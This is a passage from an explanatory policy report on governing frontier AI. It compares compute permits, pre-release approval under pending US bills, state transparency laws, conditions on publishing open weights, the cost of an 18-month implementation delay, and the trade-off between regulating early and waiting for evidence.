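Better methods would loosen the cap further. If they raise effective compute 3.5-fold a year, the regulator would have to cut the number of permits by 71% a year to hold effective compute constant. Europe's carbon market suggests this would be hard. Governments issued too many permits at first, and the price crashed. Christoph points out that they later tightened the cap and that emissions under it have fallen by about 47%. But carbon regulators had some years to correct mistakes because power plants change slowly.

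Compute permits remain a proposal. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private research. The scheme would also not cover published weights or the chips used to run finished models. The richest buyers would get most of the permits, which could strengthen the companies that already lead.

### Approval before release

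The American government already reviews some models before release, through a voluntary process that Executive Order 14409 created. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) calls its "opaque standards". In their letter, they asked how officials decide that a model is risky enough to restrict its development, release or export (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A White House group called the SI Force has also given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A later administration could drop these arrangements unless Congress made them law.

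Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
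| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None directly, but it treats self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk | None directly | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |

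The SAFE draft goes furthest. It would require evaluators to test models before a company uses them internally, as well as before release, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's rules on human oversight would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. A release licence alone would not stop a company from using an unapproved model to build the next one.

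The FRONTIER Act began with more Republican support. Three of its six original sponsors in July were Republicans, and the July version is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That version would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to a favourable analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised version sets a federal minimum instead, and the bill's former Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined it by early December.

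Whether federal law should override state AI laws is one of the main points of dispute. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state rules. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined both approaches and would have given the federal government the power to block models while overriding state AI laws.

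Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. By contrast, Sanders introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

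All bills pending in Congress expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. That need not take long, since the July FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Passing both chambers is much harder, and even a law that passed would do nothing about weights already published or models that foreign developers publish abroad.

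### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

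These laws help outsiders learn what companies are doing, but they don't require approval before training or release. They also define catastrophe narrowly. In the California and New York laws, the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a "single incident", as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A million small frauds committed with a model's help would not meet that definition, however large the total loss.

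California may go further. In November, a report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state the power to cap self-improving AI and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on it from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). On December 7, lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

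Several leading developers are based in California, so the state could affect much of the industry without waiting for Congress. But companies could move some work elsewhere, and they would probably challenge a strict law in court. Hashim and colleagues also mention a proposal to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research and development. This would slow the development of new models while leaving chips free to serve customers, though a regulator would have to distinguish research and development from serving customers.

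### Conditions on publishing weights

Approval matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't correct a mistake after publication. A regulator could require tests of modified versions, a period of hosted access before release, or proof that a model stays below a certain level of dangerous capability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers a voluntary version. It defines "red lines" as unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings that call for stronger precautions. It covers only models near the frontier in risky areas, so developers could release most open models without extra checks.

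Governments have not agreed on where to draw such lines. The framework cites a United Nations panel that considers shared thresholds urgent, and a Chinese standards committee, TC260, that recommends clearer rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses. Z.ai helped write the framework, so at least one leading publisher of open weights accepts some conditions in principle. Others may fear that conditions would amount to a ban, since nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous use.

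An American rule alone would do little to limit the AI capabilities available to the public, because Chinese developers published the best open models in late 2026. Holding back a weaker American model would also deprive users of an alternative to Chinese ones. Conditions on releasing weights work well only if they cover every leading developer, which probably requires an agreement with China.

### The cost of an 18-month delay

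Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would start 18 months after passage. The table assumes that Congress passes it at the start of 2027, when about 37 million H100e are running, and that those chips run all the time and none are retired.

| Growth of computing capacity | Stock when most measures start (million H100e) | Compared with the stock at passage | Computing done during the delay (million H100e-years) |
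|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times a year | 155 | 4.2× | 124 |
| 2.2 times a year | 121 | 3.3× | 106 |
| 32 million H100e added each year | 85 | 2.3× | 92 |
| 1.5 times a year | 68 | 1.8× | 76 |

Even in the slowest case, the stock nearly doubles before most of the law applies. A shorter delay would help a lot. The July FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for its main rules, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). At 2.6-fold annual growth, the stock would rise by about 60% in that time. It would rise by 27% in 90 days, the deadline for a federal testing programme in a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Legisletter, 2025).

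The SAFE draft regulates developers and models, so once its rules applied, they would cover work on both old and new chips. The law therefore wouldn't become a quarter as useful if the stock of chips quadrupled first. But a construction moratorium that exempted existing sites would permanently exempt everything built while it was delayed. Delay also lets companies sign more contracts, which makes stopping later more expensive.

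The delay does more lasting damage with published weights. Moonshot's last two releases were about 100 days apart. At that pace, a single developer would publish five or six generations in the 18 months before most of the law took effect. At half that pace, it would still publish two or three. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months, the public could also by then download the equal of any closed model released in the first 11 to 15 months after passage.

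The best closed models would also be much stronger by then. If their time horizon keeps doubling every 5.5 months, as it has recently, it would grow about tenfold in 18 months. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, the limits on self-improvement would take effect after the development they were meant to control.

The SAFE draft partly deals with this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these powers as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But the evaluators best able to recognize such a danger might not be inside the companies until 18 months later. Until then, the Secretary would depend on company disclosures, whistleblower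 reports and what government testers could learn from outside.

A release rule needs a long lead time because the government must first build the means to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a proposal from OpenAI, warns that such a rule is only as strong as the agency's capacity to test models. It argues that a government-run system could be faster than building a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. If each released four models a year and one team needed two months per model, the agency would need at least four teams. With only two, it would finish 12 of the 20 models each year, and the queue would grow by eight. The agency would then have to choose between delaying harmless models and approving models after weaker tests.

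### Acting early or waiting for evidence

People who want to wait before regulating can point to real losses from restraint. A stronger model might help researchers find a treatment or help defenders repair software before criminals find the flaw, and a one-year delay would deprive patients and software users of a year of those benefits. Poor tests could lead regulators to block useful models and approve dangerous ones. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, so rules could also reduce competition. If China continued at full speed, the United States might give up its lead without making the world much safer. And a law written for the models of 2026 could be badly out of date by 2028, yet hard to repeal.

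Those who want to act early reply that regulating too late is harder to correct than regulating too early. A government can approve a model three months late, but it can't recall weights that it should have blocked. Evidence also takes time to affect policy. If a study takes six months, Congress takes a year to pass a law, and the law takes effect 18 months later, the process takes three years. At recent growth rates, the stock of chips would become nearly 18 times as large in that time. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares AI to social media, where he thinks Congress let companies regulate themselves for too long.

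A simple calculation with invented figures shows what they disagree about. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $50 billion a year, so holding it back for three months of tests costs $12.5 billion. Suppose also that it might enable $1 trillion of damage, and that the tests would catch the problem half the time. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of such damage is above 2.5%. If the tests would catch the problem only one time in ten, the chance would have to be above 12.5%. Better tests therefore strengthen the case for early rules, and a rule that arrives before good tests exist may cost more than it saves.

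This favours starting different measures at different times. Hiring evaluators, giving them access to models and requiring incident reports could start within months, would cost little compared with a halt, and would produce much of the evidence that the cautious side wants. Strict limits on capability or training cost more if they turn out to be unnecessary, so the case for tying them to test results is stronger. Limits on publishing the most capable models' weights are an exception, because by the time harm is proven, nobody can undo the release.

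The objection to creating these powers early is that governments may misuse them. The senators' complaints about the current review show that this is a practical concern, since companies already face restrictions based on standards they can't see. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. An expiry date would too, but for a power to block releases it would have to fall well after the 18-month start, or the law could lapse before anyone had tested it.
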